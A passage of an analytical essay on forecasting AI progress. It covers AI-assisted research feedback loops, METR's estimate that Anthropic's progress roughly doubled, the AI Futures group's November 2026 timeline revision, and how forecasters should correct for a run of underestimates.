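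The similar-data explanation is the easiest to test from outside. Recent models train on more code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their general ability rises. Ivanov thinks this matters little, because among open models the loss on code correlates strongly with the loss on web text and other material. But even with a strong correlation across models of very different sizes, the loss on one kind of text could still shift by a few hundredths of a unit, and OpenAI's whole recent fall is only about 0.15. OpenAI's test also uses its own code, which could resemble its training data more than Ivanov's public files do. Mowshowitz mentions two more possible problems, a change of tokenizer after GPT-4 and the small amount of held-out text, but the tokenizer change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026.

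Forecasters will probably learn whether the new pace lasts well before they learn its cause. Over half a year, the loss would fall by 0.078 at the new pace and by 0.011 at the old one. If base models usually land within about 0.02 of their trend, these predictions are more than three standard deviations apart, and a new model exactly on the faster line would favour the new pace by about 270 to 1. That result would not identify the cause, because a backlog that takes another year to use up would also produce it. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. If that is right, the pace matters considerably, since the loss would take five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.69 at the new pace and over three years at the old one.

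### When capability speeds up its own drivers

Unlike the other explanations, AI-assisted research creates a feedback loop. The worked forecast assumes that software adds a fixed amount to capability each year while compute grows. If more capable AI makes researchers faster, the yearly gain from software depends on the capability already reached, so two independent trends no longer describe progress.

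A small extension of the worked model shows the effect. Suppose that compute adds 5 index points a year and software adds 9, and let x be the number of points gained since today:

yearly gain = 5 + 9 × 2^(x/h)

The number h sets how many points of capability it takes to double the pace of software progress, after allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. If that difficulty grows faster than AI's help, h is negative and software progress slows down.

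| Pace of software | Points gained after 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 14 | 28 |
| Doubles with every 20 points | 17 | 49 |
| Halves with every 40 points | 13 | 25 |

After one year the three cases are within four points of each other, which is close to the error in predicting a single model's score. By the end of the second year, the case with strong feedback is more than 20 points ahead. Shortly after two and a half years, its predicted capability becomes infinite, so some limit that the equation leaves out, such as the compute available for experiments, must slow progress before then. A forecaster who waits to estimate h from the scores will have little warning. Direct evidence about how much AI helps researchers is therefore more useful than another year of capability scores.

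METR spent eleven weeks collecting such evidence at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal figures on benchmarks, compute and staffing. It found that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

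Outsiders can check only some of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't work out a likelihood for evidence they haven't seen, so they have to treat the 80% as an expert's opinion. It deserves real weight because METR had unusual access, but much less than a measurement with a published error.

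The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across METR's alternative methods, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Here too, it is difficult to distinguish a jump from a change in slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a single jump at Mythos could explain the public models alone, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

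A different objection is that the slope did change, but perhaps not because of AI assistance. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that the slope of OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. Each company therefore had one speedup of about the same size, and Anthropic's could have come from making the same switch to large-scale reinforcement learning later. Nobody credits AI assistance for the 2024 speedup, because the agents of the time weren't good enough.

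This is a serious alternative explanation for the start of Anthropic's acceleration, and it is compatible with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. After a one-time switch of method, progress should follow a new straight line, whereas feedback should keep bending the line upwards. A year of data, including several unreleased models, can show that the slope has changed, but probably not whether it is still changing.

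### How much faster researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. If software supplies a share w of the growth in effective compute, on a log scale, and training compute keeps its old pace, a doubling of the total requires software to improve

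1 + 1/w

times as fast as before. With the earlier priors of 2.5× a year for compute and 8× for software, w is 0.69 and the factor is about 2.4. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

If labour and experimental compute matter equally and their effects multiply, doubling labour multiplies the rate of discovery by only √2, so a software gain of 2 to 3 times requires a labour gain of 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up easy ideas faster, and human staff numbers can't grow quickly enough to compensate. Cotra therefore puts the necessary speedup today at perhaps 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions.

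Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. This only weakly supports Cotra's figure, since people are poor judges of their own productivity. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (July 2026), Kwa used a more objective measure, the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merge per day, which is eight times what it was before AI. From this, Kwa argued only for a speedup above 2 times from coding agents. If the true speedup in November was nearer 3 times than 10, then by Cotra's reasoning AI can't explain most of a doubling.

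Opinion on this has moved quickly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd listed a feedback loop at Anthropic as one possible explanation for faster progress, but found two others more plausible. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### The AI Futures revision of November 2026

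Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, revised their forecasts five days after METR's report. They took its estimates to mean that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

The revised forecasts are for the Superhuman AI Researcher, a milestone that comes after the Automated Coder. It is reached roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. Now all the forecasters in the group think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

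They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7× speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

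The last method applies Bayes' rule in a simple way. The group's computer model generates thousands of possible histories, and the forecaster discards those that don't match what happened. The remaining histories are a sample from the posterior. This is better than adjusting the settings by hand, because anyone can see how the evidence changed the forecast.

If fewer than 4% of the simulations reach a speedup of 1.7, the forecast rests on rare combinations of parameters that the forecasters had thought unlikely, perhaps for good reason. Such an improbable outcome is also evidence against the model. It would multiply the odds in favor of a rival model that had given it a 20% chance by at least five. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge the problem and discuss several ways their model might have been wrong, but reach no strong conclusions. When they also required the simulations to show a speedup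 of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates became later, because simulations that fit both figures have slower growth.

The choice of input matters more than the choice of method. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a log scale, it speeds up progress by 2^0.8, or 1.74 times, close to the group's figure. METR's estimate of 1.4 times, from the analysis with all developers' models, would give 1.4^0.8, or 1.3 times, within the range Greenblatt had expected. A forecaster should therefore run the filter with a distribution for the speedup that gives some weight to 1.3 and some to 2 or more, which would keep a substantial chance of dates after 2027. The methods in the table share much of their evidence, as the group's three earlier anchors did, so their agreement adds little confidence.

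### Learning from a run of errors

Revisions can also draw on forecasters' past accuracy. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that most people had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

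| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
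| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize kind | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers) | September 2026 |

Other forecasts had smaller errors. Todd's own forecast of a 6-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 seems on track, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far.

The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared each measurable prediction with what happened and found that progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, with more data, the figure was about 75%. The errors varied by subject. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at $20 billion a year against $18 billion.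 Moving every date earlier because "everyone underestimates AI" would have made the scenario less accurate.

A run of errors in one direction can call for a shift in the forecast, wider intervals, or both. Five results might exceed their forecasts by an average of 1.5 standard deviations, using the standard deviation originally stated for each forecast. That average would be good evidence of a lasting bias if the errors were independent, but errors in AI forecasts share causes. One unexpected advance, such as reasoning models, can push scores on several benchmarks above their forecasts at once, and it may not happen again in the next period.

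Suppose that the errors have a correlation of 0.6 for this reason. By the formula for overlapping evidence, five errors are then worth only about 1.5 independent ones. With a prior for the lasting bias centred on zero and a standard deviation of one unit, the posterior mean is

1.5 × 1.47 / (1 + 1.47) = 0.89

The forecaster should raise the next forecast by about 0.9 units and widen its interval by about 19%, because the bias is still uncertain. If the errors were independent, the shift would be 1.25 units and the interval would be only 8% wider. Widening the old interval to cover the misses without raising the forecast would leave too much probability on slow progress.

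Forecasters can check whether they have corrected enough by asking whether they expect to move their dates earlier again next year. If they do, they should move them now, because today's probabilities should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. The AI Futures group moved its dates several years later in its December 2025 model, then earlier during 2026. These opposite revisions suggest intervals that were too narrow more than a constant bias.

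In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He traces many of his errors to this decision, because progress stayed on the faster trend. A mixture that gave half its probability to each trend would have had the same average but would have assigned substantial probability to the actual outcome. A forecast made in December 2026 needs at least three components: a return to the earlier pace, the current pace, and further acceleration from AI-assisted research.
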